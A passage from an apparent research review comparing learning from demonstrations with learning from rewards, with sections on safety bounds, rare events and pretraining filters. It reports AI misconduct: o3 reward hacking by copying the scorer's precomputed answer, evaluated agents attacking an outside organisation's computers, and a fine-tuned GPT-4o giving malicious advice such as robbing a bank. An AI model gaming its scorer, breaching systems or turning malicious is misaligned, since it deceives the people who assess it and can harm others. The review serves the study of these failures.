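In the hardest scenes, adversarial imitation, which uses no outside score, reduced the failure rate from 5.79% to 4.21%, and combining imitation with a safety reward reduced it to 2.59%. Across all scenes, adversarial imitation did slightly better than the combination, so the safety reward mattered mainly where good demonstrations were scarce. A car trained on rewards alone swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in ordinary traffic it failed more often than a plain imitator.

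Two features of the test make the result harder to interpret. First, the combined policy covered less distance than the imitators, and a car that makes less progress may meet fewer hazards. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the policy drive further with no major loss of safety, which weakens this explanation. Second, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In a sample of 40 failures from each method, 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of adversarial imitation's occurred because the car had departed from the recording and a replayed vehicle ran into it. This probably makes the combined method look worse than it is.

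Later work tried to train driving policies without human demonstrations. In *self-play*, copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulation, and the policy learns from rewards as the copies interact. GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, produced robust simulated drivers this way. *CaRL* (2025) trained a planner on simple rewards without self-play and scored almost as high on a standard driving benchmark, 93.1 against GIGAFLOW's 93.8. CaRL needed a thousandth of the simulated experience but similar computing power, because GIGAFLOW's simulator was much faster.

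A policy trained with copies of itself may develop habits that no human driver shares. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. They got through junctions without collisions and nearly always turned from the correct lane, but they ignored stop signs. They also relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate, which may be because they had only encountered copies of themselves in training. They performed worse than GIGAFLOW on two benchmarks.

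Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving it takes to correct this. Their reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They cloned a small policy from human recordings, froze it, and added a penalty during self-play:

λ × KL(cloned policy ‖ self-play policy)

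The program computes the penalty in the situations that the self-play policy reaches. Because of the direction of the divergence, the penalty is large when the policy drops actions that the cloned drivers would take.

They then put each policy among replayed human traffic:

| Training | Human driving data | Collisions | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
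| Self-play alone | none | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with a cloned policy | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with a cloned policy | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with a cloned policy | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut the rate of at-fault collisions by two thirds, although the policy left the road slightly more often. With only ten minutes of data, the policy had more collisions overall than with none, perhaps because the cloned policy was too poor to be a useful guide. Training used somewhat more human data than this half hour, since even pure self-play took its maps, starting positions and destinations from recordings of real traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) pursues the same aim by using a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play.

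### Robots that learn from their own attempts

A physical robot can't practise for sixty simulated years, so its developers have to get more out of each attempt. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7, published a method for this with a model called π∗0.6. It started from demonstrations and then improved as follows:

1. The robot attempted the task, and in some attempts a person took over to correct it.
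2. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network learned to estimate how far the robot was from finishing successfully.
4. A program marked each action as good or bad according to whether it brought success closer than expected.
5. The policy trained on all the data with the mark as an extra input, and in use the operator always asked for "good".

On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry, the company reported more than twice as many completed tasks per hour and about half as many failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. The final training step resembles cloning, but the marks it uses come from a reward. The method improves the robot through demonstrations as well as rewards, because a human correction is a demonstration recorded in a situation that the robot's mistake produced.

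Rewards are most useful for correcting mistakes that all the demonstrators share, which sampling at a low temperature can't remove. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an agent built to learn from such demonstrators. The recordings it learns from contain only situations, so it works out the demonstrator's actions through its own exploration. It then switches between following the demonstrator and relying on its own experience, depending on which it estimates is better. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learner without demonstrations.

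### Do rewards teach language models more general skills?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using tasks whose rules they could change. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, the usual name for behaviour cloning of example answers.) In one task, a model had to combine four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test with new rules. In another, the model navigated city streets using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

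Both methods continued from the same model, which had already had some fine-tuning on examples. These are the scores under the new rules for the versions of the tasks that used only text:

| Task | Before further training | After cloning | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Cloning made the model much worse at anything but the rule it had practised, while reward training improved it a little under rules it hadn't trained on. But reward training depended on the cloning that came first, because the original model didn't follow the instructions or produce answers in a usable format, which left nothing for the rewards to reinforce.

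*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claim that cloning generalises poorly. The instructions in the card task state what the face cards are worth, but that statement never changed in the training examples, so a model could ignore it and still match every answer. A robot that has only ever put rubbish in the bin can likewise ignore the instruction to do so. When Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during training, cloning generalised well to new ones. When they also added worked reasoning to the examples, it matched or beat reward training, even on harder problems.

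The reply weakens the general claim in Chu and colleagues' title, but someone still had to notice that the demonstrations were too uniform and write more varied ones, whereas an agent trained on rewards generates its own variety by practising. That variety is limited to the tasks its designers provide.

### Do rewards add ability or select it?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether reward training gives a language model new abilities. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

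Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of its attempts. After reward training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 10% to 60%. With 64 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves six, but the base model almost certainly solves all ten, since its chance of failing a given problem every time is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%.

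Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models did better than their base models when each had few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. This suggests that reward training mostly makes good answers more frequent and loses some rarer ones. Training on demonstrations written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve, which reward training had not done.

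Several groups disputed the conclusion. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure because, with hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, the reward-trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. After more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, their small model solved some kinds of problem that its base model never solved in any number of attempts they tried. In support of the original conclusion, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash* that reward training usually lost more solutions than it gained.

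Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that prior knowledge could not explain the results. They taught a model each operation separately, then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that combined two. The model learned to combine two operations and also became better at combining three or more, which it had never practised. Training a model to imitate correct solutions to the same two-operation problems gave little of this improvement. The models in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* usually failed at this kind of combination.

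The two positions are closer than they look. Reinforcement learning can reward only behaviour that the model produces, so each round selects among things the model can already do. But each round can build on the last. If a model performs each of two independent skills correctly 1% of the time, it will get both right in about one attempt in 10,000. Once rewards on simpler problems have raised each skill to 90%, it will get both right 81% of the time. The base model could already perform every step, but the whole sequence was too rare to find in practice by sampling.

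If reward training only favoured answers that were already probable, a better sampling method should be able to replace it. Power sampling, one such method, recovers part of the gain, but it fell well short of reward-trained models on mathematics in the test by Zhang, Lu and colleagues. This gap suggests that reward training does more than favour probable answers, but it doesn't prove it, because a correct answer may not be the most probable one and the sampler may fail to find the most probable answers.

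### How current models combine the two

Developers of the leading language models of 2026 publish few details of their training, but the broad sequence is well known. A model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. It then learns to imitate selected examples of good answers. After that, it is trained on rewards. Some come from models of human preferences, a method that developed from the backflip experiment, and others come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers often use this model to write new examples for the next round of imitation.

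In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek documented one such process in detail in its paper on the model DeepSeek-R1. It first experimented with training a text-prediction model on rewards for correct answers, without giving it examples of reasoning. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the final model, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and then applied rewards. As in the driving experiment, a reward for success produced effective behaviour that people found strange, and a small number of demonstrations made it more human.

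*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a method that clones a policy from demonstrations, then trains it on rewards with a KL penalty for departing from the cloned policy. To come within ε of the best possible performance, an agent without demonstrations needs practice on the order of 1/ε². With n demonstrations, it needs on the order of 1/(ε²n), leaving out factors that depend on the size of the task, so ten times as many demonstrations reduce the bound tenfold. The same rate holds if the agent has to learn the reward from human comparisons. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is already close to optimal, so it doesn't cover the case in which rewards correct a bad demonstrator's mistakes.

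### The case for learning from experience

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation is approaching its limit. They write that developers have already used most of the high-quality human data in mathematics, programming and science. New theorems and technologies can't be in that data, because people haven't discovered them yet. Human judges also limit what an agent can learn, because if a person scores a plan before anyone carries it out, the agent can't learn a strategy that is better than the person realises.

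Silver and Sutton's alternative is an agent that acts over long periods and learns from measured results. For a user who wants to be fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

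One reply is that a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. If it has one chance in a million of solving a problem, a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail, and it will learn nothing from the reward. If imitation first raises that chance to 1%, a thousand attempts will contain about ten successes. AlphaProof's human proofs may have served this purpose. AlphaGo Zero did without human demonstrations, but one side wins every game of Go, so even random play produces useful rewards, whereas most problems in mathematics give a beginner no partial success to learn from.

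The stronger reply is that success in some tasks depends on what people already do. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right if everyone does the same. Copies of a policy cannot find out which side local drivers use by practising with each other, because they get the same reward either way. Languages, manners and many professional standards work the same way. A policy can learn which convention people follow only from contact with them or recordings of them.

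This reply supports a limited role for human data. In the experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues, thirty minutes of human driving provided most of the benefit, and more than sixty years of simulated practice provided the rest. Silver and Sutton could accept that, since they propose only to stop treating human data as the main source of skill, not to discard it. Their argument is strongest where an outcome is easy to measure and hard to fake, as in formal proof. It is weaker for a goal such as fitness, where an agent could raise someone's step count without making them healthier.

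### When the score is the problem

The fitness example describes reward hacking, the characteristic failure of training on rewards. Better training can make it worse, because a more capable agent is more likely to find behaviour that the score's designers didn't foresee. The Pong agent that never tried to win is an early example of reward hacking. More recently, the self-play policies for Tartu exploited their reward at the stop lines of traffic lights. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* lists this among the likely reasons they fell short of GIGAFLOW.

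Language models do this in more elaborate ways, because they can often read or alter the program that scores them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to make a program faster. It searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already computed, and returned that. When asked afterwards whether this fitted the user's intentions, it answered no in all ten trials. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% on another set of tasks, probably because the model could not see how the scoring worked there.

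A misunderstanding of the task probably doesn't explain this, since the model could state what the user wanted. Its training had rewarded high scores, so a score that is harder to manipulate may help more than clearer instructions.

The problem has continued in newer systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) examined agents that had attacked an outside organisation's computers during a cybersecurity evaluation. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers. We would expect agents to be interested in the scorer if training had rewarded high scores by whatever means. But the agents were being evaluated at the time, and we can't tell from their behaviour alone which stage of training produced that interest.

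A policy trained by imitation has no reward to exploit during training, but it will copy any exploit in its demonstrations. This matters more as developers train models on the output of earlier, reward-trained models, because an exploit that one model discovered can pass to the next as an ordinary demonstration.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Demonstrations | Rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
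| Needs | Recordings of competent behaviour | A score and, usually, somewhere to practise | Recordings and a score, often with less of each kind of experience |
| Can reach | Demonstrated skills, new combinations of them, and fewer scattered errors | Behaviour nobody can demonstrate, if practice sometimes earns a reward | Better performance than the demonstrators in a style that people recognise |
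| Typical failure | Errors grow in unfamiliar situations, and shared mistakes persist | Reward hacking and habits incompatible with people | Either failure, depending on the weight given to each part |
| Failures in the hardest driving scenes (Lu and colleagues) | 5.79% | 4.33% | 2.59% |
| Collisions at fault in replayed traffic (Cornelisse and colleagues) | 1.6% with 52 days of data and simulated practice | 2.1% | 0.7% with 30 minutes of data |
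| Best suited to | Tasks with plentiful good examples and no reliable score | Tasks with cheap practice and a score that is hard to fake | Tasks in which success is measurable but human conventions matter |

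## If unsafe actions are missing from the data, will the model avoid them?

An imitator that copies the exploits in its demonstrations should also avoid harmful acts that the demonstrations don't contain, and it mostly does in situations like the recorded ones. But behaviour cloning only makes a missing act improbable, without marking it as harmful. The act can still appear in an unfamiliar situation or after further training on something apparently unrelated.

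### The argument from vases

People tidying a house avoid knocking over vases because they know nobody wants a broken one. A robot rewarded only for tidying quickly has no such reason, and might knock a vase off a table to save a second. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks (2022) argues that a robot trained to model how people tidy would be unlikely to do this. If nobody knocks over a vase in the training data, doing so is far from anything the model has learned to produce, whatever objective the user chooses.

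Marks considers an agent built from a generative model that learns from human trajectories and their scores. A user then asks the model for a high-scoring trajectory. Marks compares this to using an image generator to make a picture of a cat. The generator produces a normal-looking cat because it draws from the distribution of real pictures, whereas adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" score produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur.

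Marks lists three safety advantages that agents trained on demonstrations have over agents that learn by trial and error. They don't act during training, so they can't break anything while they learn. Their data also reflect human values that the objective leaves out, such as the value people place on vases. And they are less likely to do anything new, which means they miss some good ideas but are also less likely to deceive, hack rewards or resist being switched off. These advantages depend on people being able to demonstrate a safe way of doing the task, even a clumsy one. Marks finds that plausible for tending a kitchen and less so for managing a power grid.

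He calls parts of the argument sketches, says he isn't very confident in all of it, and raises several objections himself. One is that a model may produce new behaviour when its input is new. He replies that the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model GPT-3 responded to nonsense with fairly normal pictures and text. He takes this as weak evidence that an imitator in a strange situation would at least be predictable and safe. A normal picture is a harmless response to nonsense, but predictable behaviour may be unsafe in a machine that moves, such as a car that keeps to its normal speed on black ice.

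Another objection is that the model might reproduce people's choices by internally planning three steps ahead in a human-like model of the world. If it came to plan four steps ahead, its behaviour might change only slightly, but in a direction people would not expect. Marks doubts that the result would look very odd.

Marks also points out that bad behaviour may differ very little from good behaviour, as when one arm movement hits a vase and another misses it by a centimetre. Finally, a model might acquire goals of its own and imitate people only while that serves those goals. He concedes that generative modelling does not address this last problem.

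### Three reasons for a gap in the data

Suppose 10,000 hours of recordings from people operating household robots contain no broken vase. The operators may have been careful, the rooms may have had no vases, or somebody may have deleted the breakages before training.

If the operators were careful, the recordings show how they steered around vases, and the model can learn to do the same. This is the case Marks describes, and the most favourable one. Even here, careful operators never set a vase wobbling, so no recording shows how to steady one. ALVINN's recordings similarly lacked examples of recovering near the edge of the road.

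If the rooms had no vases, the data doesn't show what the operators would have done near one. Rajaraman and colleagues proved their lower bound using situations like this, in which the learner has to guess both what the demonstrator would do and where each action would lead. A real network would generalise from similar situations instead. It might treat the vase like a table leg, which the operators went around, or like a cushion, which they pushed aside.

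Deleting accidents from the recordings makes the operators look safer than they were, and the remaining data can still teach the habits that caused the accidents. Suppose the driver overtakes on a blind bend in 100 of 1,000 recorded drives, and two of those drives end in a crash. If an editor deletes those two, 98 of the remaining 998 drives still show a driver overtaking on a blind bend with no ill effect. A model that imitates these recordings perfectly will overtake on a blind bend in 9.8% of its drives. It will crash in about 0.2% of them, as often as the human drivers did, because overtaking there is still just as dangerous.

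In all of these cases, training does not teach the model that the missing act is bad. For example, a robot beside a vase could go around it, knock it over, or stop and wave, and every recording shows it going around. Suppose two imitators both go around with probability 0.98, but one knocks the vase over the rest of the time and the other stops and waves. Both have a log loss of 0.02 at this step, because the loss depends only on the probability of the recorded action. More training lowers the total probability of the other two actions, but the loss does not penalize knocking the vase over more than waving.

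A model also trained on text may have learned that vases are fragile and that people value them. This could make the difference between the two imitators, but the loss does not require the model to use that information when it acts.

### How much a clean record proves

Take the favourable case, in which the operators had plenty of chances to knock over a vase and never did. They might still do it occasionally. If breakages happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

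P(none) = e^(−λT)

If the operators broke no vases in 10,000 hours, their true breakage rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At a rate of λ breakages per hour, the chance of breaking nothing in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ = 3.0/T. Robots that matched the operators exactly could therefore break 300 vases in a million hours.

The true rate may well be zero, but showing with the same confidence that it is below one breakage per million hours would require three million recorded hours without a breakage.

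Only hours in which an operator could have broken something should count. If a vase was within reach for just 50 of the 10,000 hours, the limit is 3 breakages in 50 hours, or 6 in every 100 hours spent near a vase. The calculation doesn't apply if breakages were filtered out of the record, because the record would then show none however clumsy the operators were.

### What the imitator may do anyway

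Even if the operators would never knock over a vase, an imperfect copy of them might. The analysis of behaviour cloning by Foster and colleagues gives a limit on how often. The squared Hellinger distance D², which they use to compare the two, adds up [√p(τ) − √q(τ)]² over all trajectories τ. For any trajectory in which a vase falls, the demonstrator's probability p(τ) is zero, so its term in the sum is just the imitator's probability, q(τ). No other term can be negative. The imitator's total probability of producing such a trajectory is therefore at most D², and the bound that Foster and colleagues prove for D² gives

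P(imitator does the act in one trajectory) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. (Some textbooks put a factor of ½ in the definition of D². Foster and colleagues don't, so the bound needs no correction.) This step does not require a deterministic demonstrator, but it does require the demonstrator's own policy to be among the candidates.

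With a million candidates, 10,000 one-hour demonstrations and 95% confidence, the limit is 2 × 16.8/10,000, or about 0.34%. At that limit, 3,400 of every million hours would include a broken vase, which is eleven times the limit for the operators.

The limit isn't lower because a clean record is weak evidence against a policy that does the act very rarely. Compare the demonstrator with a candidate that behaves identically except that it breaks a vase in one trajectory out of 1,000. The candidate gives each recorded trajectory 0.1% less probability on average. Over 10,000 recordings, this makes the data set about 22,000 times less probable (0.999^10,000), so training will almost certainly select the safe policy. If the candidate breaks a vase once in 100,000 trajectories, the data set is only 10% less probable, and a small chance variation elsewhere in the data could outweigh that.

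The two uncertainties can also combine. If the operators do the act with probability p₀ per trajectory, the same distance gives

P(imitator does the act in one trajectory) ≤ (√p₀ + D)²

The table uses the highest p₀ consistent with the clean record. Each entry is an upper bound on the number of hours per million with a breakage.

| Clean one-hour recordings | Operators | Imitator, if operators never do it | Imitator, if operators are at their limit |
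|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 3,400 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 3 | 34 | 57 |
| 100 million | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

The first two columns of limits hold with 95% confidence and the last with at least 90%, since it relies on both bounds.

These are upper bounds, and a trained model may do far better. But for real networks the bound can be useless. A small network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 2^16,000,000 possible settings. Its log|Π| is about 11 million, so the bound stays above 100% until there are more than 22 million demonstrations. Real networks learn from far fewer demonstrations than the bound implies, but then the assurance has to come from testing, and tests for rare acts need as many hours as clean records do.

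The bound also holds only if the imitator works in the same world as the demonstrators, with the same mix of starting situations. If it moves from houses without vases to houses full of them, the bound no longer applies.

### Rare events in driving

Driving data can contain no fatal crashes even if the drivers were not unusually careful. According to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), a vehicle as safe as a human driver would have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, 10,000 hours of recordings cover 300,000 miles, so average drivers would have a 99.7% chance of recording no fatal crash.

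Near misses are also scarce. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that available traffic recordings often contain only typical behaviour, and that collecting more can be expensive or intrusive. Liu and Feng warn that imitation learning may fail in dangerous situations because data on them are so limited. They add that crash recordings alone would not be enough for training. A vehicle also needs near misses in which the driver's response prevented a crash, because these show how a successful response differs from a failed one.

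Having some examples of danger in the data doesn't guarantee that a network will learn from them. In training, a program repeatedly takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the network's weights, and applies the average change. If one example in a million shows a dangerous situation and each batch has 1,000 examples, only about one batch in a thousand will include a dangerous situation. The other batches change the weights in ways unrelated to danger.

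In the published 2024 version of their paper, Liu and Feng make this precise. They assume that ordinary examples cancel out on average and that adjustments have the same typical size in both kinds of example. If a fraction ρ of the data is critical, the variance of the average is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if only the critical examples contributed. If one example in a million is critical, that factor is a million. They describe the growth as exponential in the "rarity" of events, but they define rarity as a logarithm, so halving the frequency doubles the factor. They write that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand, whereas safety-critical perception in driving often involves ratios above a million.

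They also observe that the problem gets worse as driving gets safer, because dangerous events become rarer. A company that hires better drivers to demonstrate for the model therefore gets better examples of ordinary driving but fewer examples of recovery.

Liu and Feng offer an argument and a theorem but no experiment on imitators. The San Francisco results from Lu and colleagues are consistent with their argument, since the cloned policy failed more often in the hardest scenes than overall. But those scenes would probably be harder even with plenty of data.

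### Harmful behaviour that the training examples did not contain

A model trained on demonstrations can take harmful actions that none of them contain. Betley and colleagues discovered a case of this in 2025, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The original data set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that had a security flaw. After training on it, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

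Wang and colleagues wrote similar data sets of bad advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Each had the same broad effect. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not show the effect.

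*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes another control from the original study, in which insecure code had no such effect when the examples presented it as educational material. The code was still insecure, so the model must have been responding to something besides the code, presumably what it implied about whoever would write it.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a language model has learned from its original training text that 99.9% of advisers are careful and 0.1% are malicious. Careful advisers write insecure code in 1% of their answers, and malicious ones in 50%. After two insecure answers from the same adviser, the probability that the adviser is malicious rises from 0.1% to 71%. A model that continues in character will then give malicious advice about money too. If a teacher has asked for an example of insecure code, careful and malicious advisers are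 equally likely to provide it, so the probability stays at 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues found something similar to this calculation inside GPT-4o, although training a network does not literally perform it. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into about two million components, many of which people can interpret. Training on bad advice strengthened a component they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it artificially in the original model made that model malicious too, and weakening it in the retrained models reduced their malice. They produced the same broad effect by rewarding a model for wrong answers without showing it examples of them. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, which suggests that the malicious character was already available in the model.

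This complicates the argument from vases. The examples of car advice contained no bank robberies, but GPT-4o had already read about them in the billions of pages it was trained on earlier. An action is missing from a model's data only if it is missing from every stage of training, and few people who train a model on their own demonstrations know what the earlier data contained.

The same mechanism can help Marks. Wang and colleagues took a model that had started giving malicious answers and trained it on about 200 examples of good ones, which stopped the malicious answers completely. Good examples on unrelated subjects helped too. Demonstrations of care in one area may therefore make a model more careful in areas without demonstrations, though these experiments tested only language models that had previously learned good conduct.

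Most of the bad advice was synthetic, and the effect was weaker with natural data. Models trained on answers written by people became broadly malicious only if the training had made them slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training on real programming tasks that rewarded hacks led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to general malice.

### Removing harmful text from pretraining

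If a model's earliest training data can lead to harmful behaviour later, an obvious response is to remove the harmful material from those data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the training text.

The filter first checks each document for technical terms from a list. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which make up more than 90% of the total. The stricter version removes all the rest, while the gentler version uses a small classifier to decide which of them to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

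The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous questions when they could not compare a list of possible answers, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material before it was suppressed. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia text undid the suppression in the other models, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

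However, the filtered models still answered questions about hazardous topics well when they were given a passage containing the answer. Filtering had kept them from learning certain facts, but it had not weakened their ability to read or made them reluctant to help. O'Brien and colleagues tested only fairly small models with no assistant training, and measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

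### Keeping some harmful text on purpose

Results with offensive language are quite different. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on the same clean web text and added between 0% and 25% of posts from 4chan, an internet forum with a great deal of abuse. They then gave each model the beginnings of texts, many of them hostile to some group of people, and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. They also tried several ways of making the models more polite after training:

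| Treatment after training | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained only on clean text was less toxic than the other, as the argument from vases predicts, but it still scored 41.4. The clean text was not perfectly clean, and the model had probably learned to continue a text in the style in which it began, a rule that is harmless in itself but produces hostile text when the opening is hostile.

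After every treatment in the table, the model that had seen toxic text did better. "Steering" means finding the internal signals that differ between toxic and harmless text and shifting them towards the harmless side while the model writes. Li and colleagues found that the exposed model represents toxicity more distinctly, so shifting those signals affects everything else less. Strong steering did more damage to the exposed model's general ability to predict text than to the clean model's, so the comparison in the last row is slightly unfair. But with medium steering, the exposed model had a toxicity score of 8.2 and a prediction loss of 2.85, against 19.8 and 2.88 for the clean model with strong steering.

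With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data was toxic. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models. They also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to extract harmful answers. With strong steering, 46% of the prompts succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the model exposed to toxic text, a gap small enough to be chance.

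O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would reconcile the two sets of results. Knowledge of hazardous biology consists of precise facts that appear in only a few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Insulting people or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn such behaviour from ordinary language, and seeing some examples may help it recognise what to avoid. The hypothesis fits their tests of another group's models, in which filtering out toxic and harmful text did not consistently make the models harder to corrupt by retraining.

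On this account, knocking over a vase is more like an insult than like hazardous biology, because it doesn't require rare facts. The robot can do it with an arm movement it already uses for other things, and it could still make that movement if every example of a broken vase were deleted from its data.

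## Can a model of human behaviour keep an optimiser within safe bounds?

A model of human behaviour can keep an optimiser close to what people do, but it can't guarantee safety, because it gives unsafe acts a small probability and an optimiser can make those acts much more likely. Suppose a model that imitates household robot operators breaks a vase in 0.34% of hours, the limit for 10,000 clean recordings. Someone who only samples from the model will see few broken vases. But if breaking vases raises a score, and a search for high scores guides the robot, a broken vase can become almost certain. How much the probability rises depends on how the user combines the score with the model.

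### Asking for a good outcome

One way to add a goal is to ask the model for behaviour that ended well. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced the sequence model that later struggled to join trajectories in the maze tests. Besides situations and actions, its data include the *return-to-go*, the sum of all rewards from a given step to the end of the recording. The method has four steps:

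1. A program computes the return-to-go at every step of every recording.
2. The model learns to predict each action from the recent returns-to-go, situations and actions.
3. In use, the user enters the total return they want, say 10, and the model supplies an action.
4. If the action earns a reward of 2, the program lowers the request to 8 and the model supplies the next action.

If the model fits the recordings perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the probability of action a in situation s when the user requests return R:

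p(a | s, R) = p(a | s) × p(R | s, a) / p(R | s)

The model therefore starts from the demonstrators' habits and favours the actions that more often led to R.

Asking an imitation model for a high score can extract skill from recordings of unskilled behaviour. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second and reach a door in a third. Trained on 10,000 recordings of random movement, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and ordinary cloning 1.6%. Cloning only the successful recordings worked just as well (95.1%), so here the request for a high score did little more than filter the data. When data were scarce, filtering discarded too much. In the Atari game Breakout, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, cloning the best tenth of the data scored 28.5 and the Decision Transformer 267.5, although its results varied widely between runs.

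On several tasks, the model's return closely followed the return Chen and colleagues requested. They also found that requesting more than the best recorded return was useful in the game Seaquest. According to *DT-JEPA* (2026), later versions accept other kinds of request, such as a future situation or a sample demonstration.

Asking a model for a high return does not separate skill from luck. Suppose one route to the airport always takes 40 minutes, while another takes 30 minutes one day in ten and 90 minutes otherwise. Only the second route can take 30 minutes, so a model asked for a 30-minute trip always chooses it and takes 84 minutes on average. Chen and colleagues suggest conditioning the model on a distribution of returns when outcomes are uncertain.

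They also conjecture that their method doesn't need the deliberate caution of conservative Q-learning, because it only predicts actions and so has no learned estimate of future reward whose errors it could exploit. But this doesn't protect against errors in the recorded rewards. If the highest returns in the data came from an exploit, a user who requests those returns is asking the model to reproduce it.

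### Planning towards a goal

Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, kept the goal out of training altogether. They fitted a model, q, to 25 hours of driving in a simulator called CARLA. Given a laser scan of the surroundings, the car's recent positions and the traffic light, q assigns a probability density to any path over the next four seconds. In use, a program searches for the path s that maximises

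log q(s | observations) + log p(goal | s)

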